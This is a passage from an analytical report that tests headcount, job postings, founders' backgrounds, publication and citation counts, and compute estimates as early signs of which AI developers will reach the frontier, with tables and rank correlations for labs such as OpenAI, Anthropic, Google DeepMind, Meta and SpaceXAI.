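The available figures for OpenAI and Google DeepMind are older and rougher. Estimates from autumn 2025, drawn largely from market-research firms, put OpenAI at about 7,400 employees, Google DeepMind at 6,700 and Anthropic at 2,300. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, had cautioned against the higher estimates of its headcount, and press reports tended to give lower ones. The latest estimates for xAI, Meta's AI group and DeepSeek were below Anthropic's.

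Headcount in autumn 2025 worked fairly well as a coarse filter, because it separated the three leading developers from the three behind them. It was a poor guide to the order of the leaders, since Anthropic had the smallest headcount of the three and was first on Artificial Analysis' index a year later.

Anthropic's history is a more serious problem for the indicator, because it suggests that large staffs are partly a result of reaching the frontier. When Claude 3 Opus took first place on Epoch's index in February 2024, the company probably had between 300 and 400 employees, while OpenAI had about 770 the previous November. Anthropic added about 5,000 of its present 5,300 jobs after it took the lead, so a regulator who waited for it to employ 1,000 people would have noticed it about a year late.

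Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that the quality of staff matters more than their number. According to Contrary Research, he said in November 2024 that "Talent density beats talent mass" and that Anthropic had intentionally slowed hiring after a year of fast growth. The company had concentrated on hiring senior people from top companies and theoretical physicists who learned quickly. Anthropic's early record fits his view, but its headcount has since grown more than fivefold, and talent density is much harder to measure from outside than headcount.

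### What job postings add

Vacancies are public and change daily, so they might give earlier warning than staff totals. They also show that little of a large laboratory's growth is in research. In early March 2026, Denain and Hutcheson found that research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Over the previous year, the share of openings in sales and related work had risen from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. OpenAI's 21 openings for work on its own chips were 3% of its listings, which implies about 700 openings in total, with around 50 in research.

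Those figures are hard to interpret because one advertisement for a research engineer may lead to ten hires or none, and a team with 20 vacancies may be expanding or may not exist yet. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* treats postings as statements about priorities, but a short list of research vacancies could equally mean that the research teams are full or that they recruit through personal contacts. The most senior researchers probably don't get their jobs through public postings.

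Job postings are better evidence of what a company plans to build. OpenAI's chip vacancies suggested an in-house hardware programme, while Anthropic advertised no chip jobs but sought people to oversee data centres that outside partners would design and build. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) reports that DeepSeek was looking for someone to help run a data centre in Inner Mongolia, and that the start-ups MiniMax and Moonshot were also recruiting for data-centre projects. A company that intends to run its own data centres has to hire for them before they open, so such advertisements could reveal a change of scale some months ahead.

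The number of postings is a poor guide to capability. DeepSeek, though prominent, had 47 of the 1,604 postings, or about 3%. Wu and colleagues mention Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery and reviews company that has trained a model with 560 billion parameters. They didn't learn about it from job postings, because they collected postings only from six companies they already considered notable. Epoch AI's daily archive of vacancies, which covers Anthropic and OpenAI, has the same limitation.

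### Companies founded by people from leading laboratories

The companies that GCRI's list missed because they did not exist in 2020 also had no headcount to measure then. But on the day each company started, an observer could have seen where its founders had worked. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders left OpenAI in 2020, as Palazzolo notes. If founders' previous employers are a good indicator, they gave a lead time of nearly three years.

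But many other researchers have left leading laboratories to start AI companies. The table lists twelve of the best-known cases since 2020, limited to companies that set out to develop their own models.

| Company | Started | Where founders had worked | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | OpenAI | First place on Epoch's index in February 2024 |
| Character.AI | 2021 | Google | Google rehired both founders in 2024 |
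| Adept | 2022 | Google, OpenAI | Amazon hired its chief executive and much of the team in 2024 |
| Inflection AI | 2022 | DeepMind | Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of the staff in 2024 |
| Reka | 2022 | Google, DeepMind | Has not led |
| Mistral | 2023 | DeepMind, Meta | Has not led |
| xAI | 2023 | DeepMind, Google, OpenAI | Within the margin of error of the best model in July 2025 |
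| Essential AI | 2023 | Google | Has not led |
| Sakana AI | 2023 | Google | Has not led |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | OpenAI | Has not led |
| Reflection AI | 2024 | DeepMind | Has not led |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 2025 | OpenAI | Has not led |

One of the twelve (8%) reached the frontier under the strict definition. Allowing a lag of a few months adds xAI and raises the figure to 17%. A longer lag might also add Mistral. xAI does not quite fit the group, because Elon Musk started it and recruited researchers from the laboratories as co-founders.

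Both percentages are probably too high. The twelve companies attracted a lot of attention, and a start-up that failed quietly is less likely to be listed. If the true number of such companies is 50, the success rate falls to between 2% and 4%, about the same as the precision of GCRI's 2020 list. On the other hand, the companies from 2024 and 2025 have had little time to succeed, and Anthropic had not led three years after its founders left OpenAI.

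More distinguished founders don't obviously improve a company's odds. Four of the companies (Character.AI, Adept, Essential AI and Sakana AI) had founders who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. None of them has led the field. It may matter more that Anthropic's founders had already built large language models together and left OpenAI as a group. But Thinking Machines Lab also began with a group from OpenAI, and one success isn't enough to establish a pattern.

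Origins do better on recall. Of the three newcomers in the previous section's tables, this indicator would have picked out Anthropic and xAI but missed DeepSeek, whose team came largely from Chinese universities. Watching for famous researchers to resign from American companies is little help in spotting laboratories that recruit on campus, so this gap is likely to persist in China. Wu and colleagues found that technical jobs at Chinese laboratories asked for 1.6 years of experience on average, against 5.5 at American ones. Part of that difference comes from counting jobs with no stated requirement as zero, but among jobs that gave a number, the Chinese average was still only 3.4.

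The movement of staff between established companies is another possible signal. Fortune (2025) reported in June, citing an analysis by the investment firm SignalFire, that engineers at OpenAI and DeepMind were more likely to leave for Anthropic than Anthropic's engineers were to leave for either company, and that the gap was growing. Anthropic was in a strong position more than a year later, in autumn 2026, so in that sense the movement of engineers predicted its success. But Anthropic was already leading by June 2025, and good engineers may have been joining a company because it was doing well.

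Single departures are even harder to interpret. In June 2026, according to the recruiting site Zero G Talent, Google lost two prominent researchers within two days. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize for predicting protein structures, went to Anthropic. Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the transformer paper and co-founded Character.AI, went to OpenAI less than two years after Google brought him back. Google was still third in November, though five months is too short to judge the effect of losing them.

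### Meta's recruitment drive in 2025

Meta made the clearest attempt to buy a place at the frontier, starting in June 2025. It had a huge supply of chips, but its Llama 4 models, released that April, had disappointed. Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of the data-labelling company Scale AI, hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Press reports put some of the pay packages at $100 million or more. A few recruits left within weeks, including two who returned to OpenAI.

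Meta released the first model in its new Muse Spark family in about April 2026 and the fourth, Muse Spark 1.3, by 2 September. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62 on Artificial Analysis' index, behind only two models, both Claude, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). The version with that score was available only to some of Meta's partners. Meta said it had caught up with OpenAI and Anthropic (Wheatley, *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). On this index, it had caught up with OpenAI but was still slightly behind Anthropic.

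The next results are harder to compare. In October, *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) reported that Meta's new top model, Muse Wonder Full, had scored 56, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 on 58. Later that month Artificial Analysis switched to the new version of its index. *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) then gave Muse Wonder a score of 44 on 9 November. Muse Wonder is the standard model, not the Full version, so the two scores don't show that Meta's best model got worse. Muse Wonder's score was still 21 points below the 65 that Claude Fable 5.2 scored eight days later.

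Meta went from a disappointing model to third place in about 15 months. It counts as a frontier developer, at least as of September 2026, if the definition allows a lag of a few months. Since Meta already had the chips in early 2025, the new people are a plausible reason for the improvement. But they arrived along with new management and even higher spending, and nobody can say how the old team would have done with the same budget.

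Two earlier cases make buying talent look less reliable. Microsoft took over most of Inflection's staff in 2024, and Amazon hired much of Adept's team the same year. Both companies had plenty of computing power, but neither was among the leaders in November 2026. Meta bought talent on a much larger scale, which may be why it got further.

Meta's hiring would have been useful to a regulator mainly as a sign of timing. It gave about 15 months' notice that Meta, which had weak models but a great many chips, might soon have strong models. It didn't add a new company to watch, because Meta was already on both of the 2025 lists described earlier.

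## Publications and citations

Most of the researchers Meta and its rivals compete to hire became known by publishing papers. A paper lists its authors' employers, and later papers cite it, so an outsider can estimate how much research a company does and how much other researchers use that research. Until a few years ago, most important AI methods appeared in papers, so publications were a plausible way to spot a strong laboratory before it had a famous product.

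### Four ways to count

The simplest measure is the number of papers with at least one author from the company. Färber and Tampakis (2023) point out in *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* that such counts mostly measure participation in research, not impact. Total citations measure impact better, but they still favour large companies, which have more papers that can be cited. Dividing citations by the number of authors largely removes this advantage. The fourth measure is adoption, or how often developers build a company's inventions into their models.

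The choice of venues can matter as much as the choice of measure. *A Bibliographic Study on Artificial Intelligence Research* (Tiwari, Bardhan and Kumar, 2023) covered ten AI journals from 2015 to 2020. The Chinese Academy of Sciences published the most articles, and none of the most prolific authors worked for a company. A forecaster who relied on this ranking would have watched universities, because the study left out the conferences and online archives that AI researchers often prefer to journals.

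### What 66,175 papers showed

The main historical study, by Cottier and colleagues, compared companies' research as well as their training runs. They collected 66,175 AI publications from January 2010 to June 2023 and selected 23 companies, partly by citations and partly by how many notable AI systems each had built. OpenAI would have been too small to include on citations alone, so it was included because of systems that were already well known.

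The citation counts cover each paper's year of publication and the following three years. The table gives the results for six of the companies.

| Company | Publications | Average citations per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 14,550 | 23 |
| Google, without DeepMind | 10,094 | 43 |
| Meta | 3,329 | 56 |
| Baidu | 1,920 | 19 |
| DeepMind | 755 | 91 |
| OpenAI | 163 | 125 |

Apart from Baidu, the companies with fewer papers had more citations per paper. Microsoft and Google led in total papers and citations. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, came fourth by number of papers and Tencent sixth. OpenAI had the fewest papers of all 23 companies.

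The ranking by citations per author was very different. OpenAI led with an average of 96 a year, followed by Meta and then DeepMind with 47. SenseTime, a Chinese company best known for image recognition, had 37, well ahead of Microsoft's 26. The other Chinese companies, including Huawei and Tencent, were far behind Google and Microsoft. Cottier and colleagues took this as a sign of a possible gap in talent.

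To measure adoption, they identified 26 methods from companies, including the transformer, and checked which of them the ten largest publicly documented language models used. Google's methods appeared 55 times, OpenAI's 19 and Meta's 13. None of the ten models was OpenAI's, so all 19 uses of its methods were by other developers, whereas Google's total includes its own model PaLM. It is debatable whether OpenAI's demonstration that a model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt counts as an invention, and without it Meta would have been ahead of OpenAI.

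### Comparison with the leaders of 2026

One test of each measure is how many of its top three companies were among the top three developers in November 2026 (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind). The top three by number of papers or total citations include only Google, so precision and recall are both 33%. The top three by citations per author are OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind, and the top three by adoption are Google, OpenAI and Meta. Each of these lists includes two of the top developers, so precision and recall are both 67%.

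The two better measures therefore beat raw counts, but the difference was one company. They also had little lead time, because the data ran to June 2023, when OpenAI had already been first on Epoch AI's index for more than a year. Adoption also put the companies in the wrong order. Google's methods were almost three times as widely used as OpenAI's, yet in August 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that Google's models could not compete with the best American ones and that even some open Chinese models were doing better. Google recovered to third place that autumn with Gemini 4.

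SenseTime is the clearest false positive. The difference between its citations and DeepMind's was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), but it appears in none of the groups of leading developers used so far to score predictions. Its papers were probably highly cited partly because it worked in a popular field, computer vision. A computer vision conference had the highest citation index of the ten studied in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025). Citations can show that a laboratory is good at its branch of AI, but not whether that branch will produce the most capable general-purpose models.

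The companies with high paper counts have not done much better. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) ranks the top 20 organisations by the number of notable AI models they released in 2025, and Microsoft, Huawei, Tencent and SenseTime are not on the list. Alibaba is third with 11 models, behind OpenAI with 19 and Google with 12.

Cottier and colleagues were right that Chinese companies were behind, in the sense that none has led since. But anyone using citations per author to choose a Chinese company to watch would have picked SenseTime over Alibaba, despite Alibaba's later success, and DeepSeek was too new to be included. They did warn that much Chinese research happens outside the venues they covered, and noted that Tencent had received more patents since 2010 than Microsoft or Google.

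China's position in citations has since improved. According to Stanford HAI, 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers for 2024 had Chinese authors, up from 33 for 2021, while the number with American authors fell from 64 to 46. Universities write most of these papers, so the change is weak evidence of which Chinese company might reach the frontier. The 15 organisations with the most papers in the top 100 include Google, Microsoft, Tencent, Amazon and Baidu, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic.

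### Missing papers and wrong labels

OpenAI's score depended on corrections to data from OpenAlex, the catalogue that Cottier and colleagues used. OpenAlex linked only 81 works to the company, although a search of authors' stated affiliations found 236. Adding 82 works by hand doubled OpenAI's total and raised its citations from about 13,000 to 20,000. Its citations per author fell from 163 to 96, because the average number of authors a year rose from 16 to 31. OpenAI still had twice DeepMind's score, but an error of that size could have changed the ranking if the lead had been smaller.

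Some individual errors were just as serious. The catalogue at first didn't link OpenAI to the paper on GPT-3, its best-known language model at the time. It also credited OpenAI with a 2017 reprint of AlexNet, a famous image-recognition paper with 18,199 citations, because one of its authors had since joined the company. The original had no company authors, so the team removed the reprint.

Anthropic was missing from the publication rankings because it was too new, even though the same study's compute estimates put it close to Google. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), which covered generative AI research from January 2020 to March 2025, found that OpenAlex still had no Anthropic papers. A regulator relying on OpenAlex a year after Anthropic first took the lead would have concluded that the company published nothing.

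Strauss and colleagues filled the gap by collecting papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. They divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, which gave Anthropic 62 papers, OpenAI 64 and Google DeepMind 969. OpenAI's papers averaged 278 citations, Meta's 196, Anthropic's 131, Google DeepMind's 72 and Microsoft's 32. Anthropic did well, but the comparison covers only five companies, all already prominent, so it can't show how many obscure companies would have scored as well.

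Even this dataset lacked an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which has 13,000 citations. Including it would raise OpenAI's average from 278 to about 470. When a company publishes so little, a single paper can determine its rank.

### How late citations arrive

Gnewuch and Ruas found that papers collect the most citations about two years after publication. Cottier and colleagues used a four-year window, which captures that peak but makes the indicator slow. The count for any paper Anthropic published in 2021, its first year, would not have been complete until the end of 2024, ten months after Claude 3 Opus took first place on Epoch AI's index.

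If citations were counted only through the year after publication, the figures for Anthropic's first papers would have been ready at the end of 2022, 14 months before it led. Cottier and colleagues tried this shorter window and got the same top five by total citations. But the companies' citations per author then ranged from about 2 to 20, instead of 5 to 100, which makes it harder to tell an outstanding laboratory from a good one.

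The studies add a further delay. Gnewuch and Ruas published in December 2025, but their data stop at 2022. The data in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) and in Stanford HAI's 2026 publication stop at 2024. Researchers could repeat these counts more often, but the newest records are the least complete. In Stanford HAI's data, the share of AI publications with no known country of origin jumped to 39% for 2024, probably because the catalogue changed how it records affiliations.

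### Companies publish less as their work gains value

Recent bibliometric studies have found that company research is becoming less visible at the main conferences. Coakley and colleagues examined 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences and found that the share with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then declined. Gnewuch and Ruas found that the share of papers acknowledging company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a similar pattern for joint papers by companies and universities.

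Companies' share could have fallen even if they were publishing as much as before, because the five conferences in the first study grew tenfold between 2014 and 2024, and universities' output may have grown faster. The most-cited papers are stronger evidence that companies are publishing less. Stanford HAI counts 19 papers by industry alone in the top 100 for 2022 and six for 2024. Total AI publications grew by 6% in 2024, so growth elsewhere can hardly explain a drop of two-thirds. Over the same period companies came to dominate model-building, and they produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025.

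Commercial value is the most likely reason that companies publish less of their AI research. Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies have become reluctant to publish the work closest to their products, and that what they still submit may be essentially academic research. When OpenAI started in 2015, it said it would encourage its researchers to publish, but from GPT-3 onwards it kept its training procedures secret. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that some observers linked this change to models becoming economically useful.

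In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists, that the laboratory had made it harder to publish research (The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025)). The new rules included a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI (Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026)). One researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now" (Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*). DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing research.

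A sudden drop in publications seems to be a weak sign that an organisation is about to take the lead in AI. Strauss and colleagues found an especially steep fall at Google DeepMind between 2023 and 2024, and the laboratory took first place on Epoch AI's index in May 2024. But they also found notable declines at Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon University, Berkeley and the University of Washington, none of which went on to lead. A laboratory's publication count can fall because it is withholding results, because it has moved its people to product work, or because the catalogue doesn't yet include its recent papers.

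Companies still publish some research outside the conferences. Gnewuch and Ruas note that Meta released its report on the first Llama model only as a preprint, and that OpenAI put its GPT-4 report on its own website. A count of conference papers misses both reports, and a catalogue may list them without the correct company or number of citations.

### Technical reports from open-weight developers

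A technical report is a developer's account of a model's design, training and results, issued with the model. Developers of open-weight models have good reason to write detailed reports, since other people need the information to run and adapt the models. DeepSeek's reports are the best-known example. Stanford HAI could chart the amount of training data for several recent models, including DeepSeek-V3, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and GLM-4.6 from the Chinese company Z.ai, all three of which are open-weight.

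For these developers, technical reports are now a better source than citations because they can show directly whether a company can train a large model efficiently. A report comes out with the model it describes or soon afterwards, so it gives little warning of that model, but it may reveal that a company is catching up before the company reaches the frontier.

However, detailed documentation is not in itself a sign of capability. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, discloses more than DeepSeek does, publishing the training data and code for its Olmo models, but it has never been near first place. Disclosure is also declining among open models. Models with disclosed training data fell from 79% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), which tracked models on the sharing site Hugging Face.

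The larger gap is in what companies publish about their leading models. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter count, amount of training data or training time for several of their largest models. In 2023, Cottier and colleagues had to leave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 out of their adoption count because too little was public about how these models worked. The same count today would probably have to leave out most of the leading models.

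A newer approach avoids this problem by counting mentions of models. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) counts papers by company researchers that name selected American or Chinese model families in their titles or abstracts. This works for closed models too, because researchers can name a model without knowing how its developer built it. But it measures interest in released models, so it can identify a new competitor only after that competitor's first successful release.

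## Computing power

A developer has to secure chips before it can train a model, so computing power should give earlier warning than papers about existing models. It is also hard to hide, because a large data centre needs as much electricity as a city. But people use "compute" for at least four different quantities, and a company can rank near the top on one and far down on another.

### Four quantities and how outsiders estimate them

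Outsiders usually estimate a model's training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the top speed of each chip, the fraction of that speed it achieved and the length of the run. Meta trained Llama 3 405B, its largest model of 2024, on 16,000 H100s, each of which can do about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at 16-bit precision. If the chips reached 40% of that speed, 73 days of training (6.3 million seconds) would come to:

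16,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 6.3 × 10⁶ ≈ 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This total is about twice the estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the same size for the run. Each input adds error. If the chips reached 30% of their top speed instead of 40%, the total would fall by a quarter. For closed models, outsiders often have to guess the number of chips and the length of the run as well.

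The capacity a laboratory uses is a rate that covers all its work, including experiments and answering customers' requests. At the same 40% utilisation, a million H100-equivalents could in theory finish a run of GPT-4's size in about 14 hours. But no laboratory uses all its chips to train one model. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its 2025 capacity roughly evenly between research and serving users, and that experiments took up most of the research share in 2024. Meta had built a cluster of 100,000 H100s by the end of 2024, but the largest run it disclosed in 2025 used 32,000, for a model it never released. A company's largest run can therefore badly understate its capacity.

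The capacity a parent company owns can be several times larger again. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world total. Google rents much of this to other companies and uses some of the rest for search and advertising. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, but only Google was among the top three developers of November 2026, because the other two, OpenAI and Anthropic, rent their chips. A watch list of the five owners would have a precision of 20% and a recall of 33%.

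Analysts work out who owns AI chips from chip makers' sales and the owners' financial filings and spending. Some of the chips they count are still in storage or waiting to be installed. By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of these were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

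Analysts estimate capacity under construction by measuring buildings and counting cooling units on satellite images, because the heat a site can remove limits the power its chips can draw. They also read planning, power and pollution permits, but these can be badly incomplete. In spring 2025, environmental lawyers photographed 35 gas turbines at xAI's site in Memphis, Tennessee, although the company had applied for a permit for only 15.

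### Google's early lead and OpenAI's rise

Training compute is the only one of these measures with good coverage of the 2010s, when Google and DeepMind held most of the records. By later estimates, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2017. OpenAI matched that in May 2020 with GPT-3. Google moved ahead again in April 2022 with PaLM, at about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Less than a year later, OpenAI's GPT-4 used roughly eight times as much.

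GPT-3 is probably the best example of training compute being a useful early sign that an organisation would reach the frontier. OpenAI published the model's training compute in the GPT-3 paper, 22 months before GPT-3.5 took first place on Epoch's index. Other large runs were false alarms. In 2021, AI21 Labs in Israel, Naver in South Korea and Inspur in China each trained a model with more parameters than GPT-3, but none has led since.

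From 2023, the capacity that laboratories use is a better guide to their growth. OpenAI is the only leading laboratory that has disclosed its power capacity over time. It had about 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that OpenAI's computing power grew faster than its power use over those two years, about 17-fold compared with about tenfold, because newer chips do more work per watt.

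### Estimates for December 2025

Epoch AI has estimated how much computing capacity each of five laboratories used at the end of 2024 and 2025. The table gives the medians in millions of H100-equivalents, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Laboratory | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.38 (0.28–0.49) | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 (0.21–0.78) | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) |
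| Anthropic | 0.21 (0.15–0.30) | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 (0.12–0.48) | 0.996 (0.61–1.64) |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 (0.17–0.24) | 0.615 (0.55–0.70) |

The quality of the evidence varies a lot between rows. For OpenAI, Epoch AI starts from the disclosed 1.9 GW and allows a 10% chance that this includes cooling and other overheads. It then divides the power among the types of chip that Nvidia was selling as OpenAI expanded. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts including its server and the surrounding equipment, so a megawatt can run about 690 of them. A megawatt of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips provides about 1,210 H100-equivalents, so the estimate depends heavily on the mix of chips. As a check, Epoch AI repeated the estimate for 2025 using OpenAI's reported payments to cloud companies and got 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the main figure. For 2024, the estimate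 based on payments was about a third higher than the one based on power.

The main source on Anthropic's computing power is a memo in which OpenAI, a rival, told its own investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. Anthropic's reported spending on compute was only 42% of OpenAI's that year, which is hard to reconcile with the memo unless Anthropic expanded late in the year or paid much less for its chips. As a partial check, Epoch AI estimates that the campus Amazon has built for Anthropic in Indiana has 470,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic also rents many chips elsewhere, so a total above 1 million H100-equivalents is plausible.

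Google DeepMind's figure comes from the other direction, starting with what the parent owns:

4.98 million owned × 69% running × 46% used by DeepMind ≈ 1.58 million

The 69% allows for chips that Google has bought but not yet installed. The 46% is the average of two guesses: that DeepMind's models use 35% of the half of Google's capacity that serves its cloud business, and 57% of the other half. Epoch AI makes a similar calculation for Meta, assigning about half of the company's running chips to its AI laboratory and the rest to the systems that choose posts and advertisements. In its documentation, Epoch AI calls that split "pretty rough" and "vibe-sy", which explains why Meta has the widest interval relative to its size.

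SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval. Most of its chips were in two data centres near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, and SpaceX has published details of both. Those sites held about 554,000 H100-equivalents, and rented or smaller facilities bring the total to roughly 615,000. The documentation gives 635,000 because it allows for a one-in-three chance that part of the next group of chips was already running on 31 December.

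The totals also depend on which chips are counted as a company's own. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and counting the chips it uses for this could add up to a quarter to OpenAI's figure. Epoch AI follows each company's own accounting. It leaves these chips out because OpenAI didn't pay for them in 2025 and booked only 20% of the revenue from them, but it counts the chips that cloud companies use to sell access to Claude towards Anthropic's total because Anthropic pays for those.

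### Does more compute predict a higher rank?

Spearman's rank correlation is a simple way to compare the compute ranking with later results. It equals 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

By mid-November 2026 Anthropic had the best model and OpenAI the second best. Google was third, with a score of 61 on Artificial Analysis' index, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Meta appears to have been fourth, ahead of SpaceXAI, but the evidence is thin. On one component of the index, a test of long office projects, Meta's Muse Wonder scored 1,659 points and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 scored 1,638, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

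| Laboratory | Rank by compute, December 2025 | Rank by best model, November 2026 | Difference (d) | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Meta | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| SpaceXAI | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 6. With n = 5 laboratories, the correlation is:

1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 36 ÷ 120 = 0.7

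A correlation of 0.7 sounds strong, but five items can appear in 120 orders, and 14 of them match the compute ranking at least this well. Someone who ranked the laboratories at random would do as well about 12% of the time. The result also moves a great deal with small and reasonable changes:

| Change | Correlation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7 |
| SpaceXAI was fourth and Meta fifth | 0.6 |
| Anthropic used more compute than Google DeepMind | 0.9 |
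| Meta used more compute than Anthropic | 0.4 |
| Standings from August 2026 | 0.1 or 0.3 |
| Compute at the end of 2024, standings from January 2026 | 0.3 |

Epoch AI's intervals are consistent with either change in compute order. The result also depends on the choice of index. Lee reported that Epoch's own index ranked OpenAI first and Anthropic second when GPT-6 Astra came out. Using that order for the top two would also give 0.9.

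The ranking by compute matched the ranking by capability poorly in August 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) put SpaceXAI, which had the least compute of the five, level with OpenAI and behind only Anthropic. Google was near the bottom. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) notes that when Google released that model at the end of September, it had gone more than seven months without a new closed model above its cheaper Flash range. If OpenAI was narrowly ahead of SpaceXAI, the correlation between the two rankings is 0.1 with Google in fifth place and 0.3 with Google in fourth.

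Compute figures from the previous year are no better at predicting model performance. At the end of 2024, Google DeepMind ranked first by compute, followed by OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and xAI. About a year later, OpenAI led the Artificial Analysis benchmark with 50 points, followed by Anthropic with 49 and Google with 48, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*. Meta, third by compute, had the weakest models of the five.

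Even a perfect correlation would be hard to interpret, because Epoch AI picked these laboratories for being among the largest users of compute. OpenAI had less than three times as much as SpaceXAI, and over such a narrow range, differences in staff, methods and release dates can easily hide the effect of compute. The selection also leaves out laboratories that did well with less compute. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot, scored 46 on Artificial Analysis' index in October, two points more than Meta's Muse Wonder scored in November. If Moonshot were included, Meta would probably rank below fourth.

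The compute ranking looks better as a way of choosing organisations. Its top three are also the top three developers of November 2026, so precision and recall are both 100%. But all three were already obvious choices, because each had held first place before December 2025. Epoch AI also did not publish the full set of estimates until September 2026, which gave readers who waited for them only two months' notice.

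### Catching up with a tenth of the compute

Laboratories with far less compute than their rivals are more useful for judging whether compute matters. Epoch AI's essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) argues that a tenfold shortfall is probably too large to make up. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese start-ups MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

A laboratory with little compute can catch up by using it more efficiently, but only if its methods help it more than they help rivals with more compute. If everyone adopts a method that halves the compute needed for training, a tenfold gap in compute is still tenfold. The essay applies this test to invention, copying and distillation.

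The essay concludes that invention probably favours the laboratories with more compute. Researchers need a lot of compute to find out whether an idea works at scale, and some inventions, including the transformer, save more as runs get larger. Richer companies can also pay researchers more. Those early in their careers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as their counterparts at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. Google and OpenAI produced modern language models, the scaling laws that describe how these models improve with size, and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On the other hand, scarcity might help poorer laboratories invent, because it forces them to look for savings. A risky method also costs less to try on a small run than on a huge one.

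The case that developers can catch up by copying is somewhat stronger. A small academic team came fairly close to the accuracy of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-structure system, within seven months and with little public information. Several companies released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. But a company that understood a rival's method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train its own model, and the rival would keep improving meanwhile. MiniMax and Z.ai spend more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they would not need to do if they could copy everything that mattered. The best-resourced laboratories can also read open-weight developers' papers and use their ideas.

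Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is the most promising route because it mostly helps whoever is behind. In its strict form, it uses the probabilities that the stronger model gives to every possible next word. Outsiders who pay for access normally get only the finished text, so rivals train on that instead. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude's outputs.

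How much compute distillation saves depends on the test. DeepSeek used its R1 model to train several smaller ones. The one with 7 billion parameters scored 92.8% on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, against 97.3% for R1, but 49.1% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, against 71.5% for R1. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only one part of its recipe, so a sixfold saving is best read as an upper limit.

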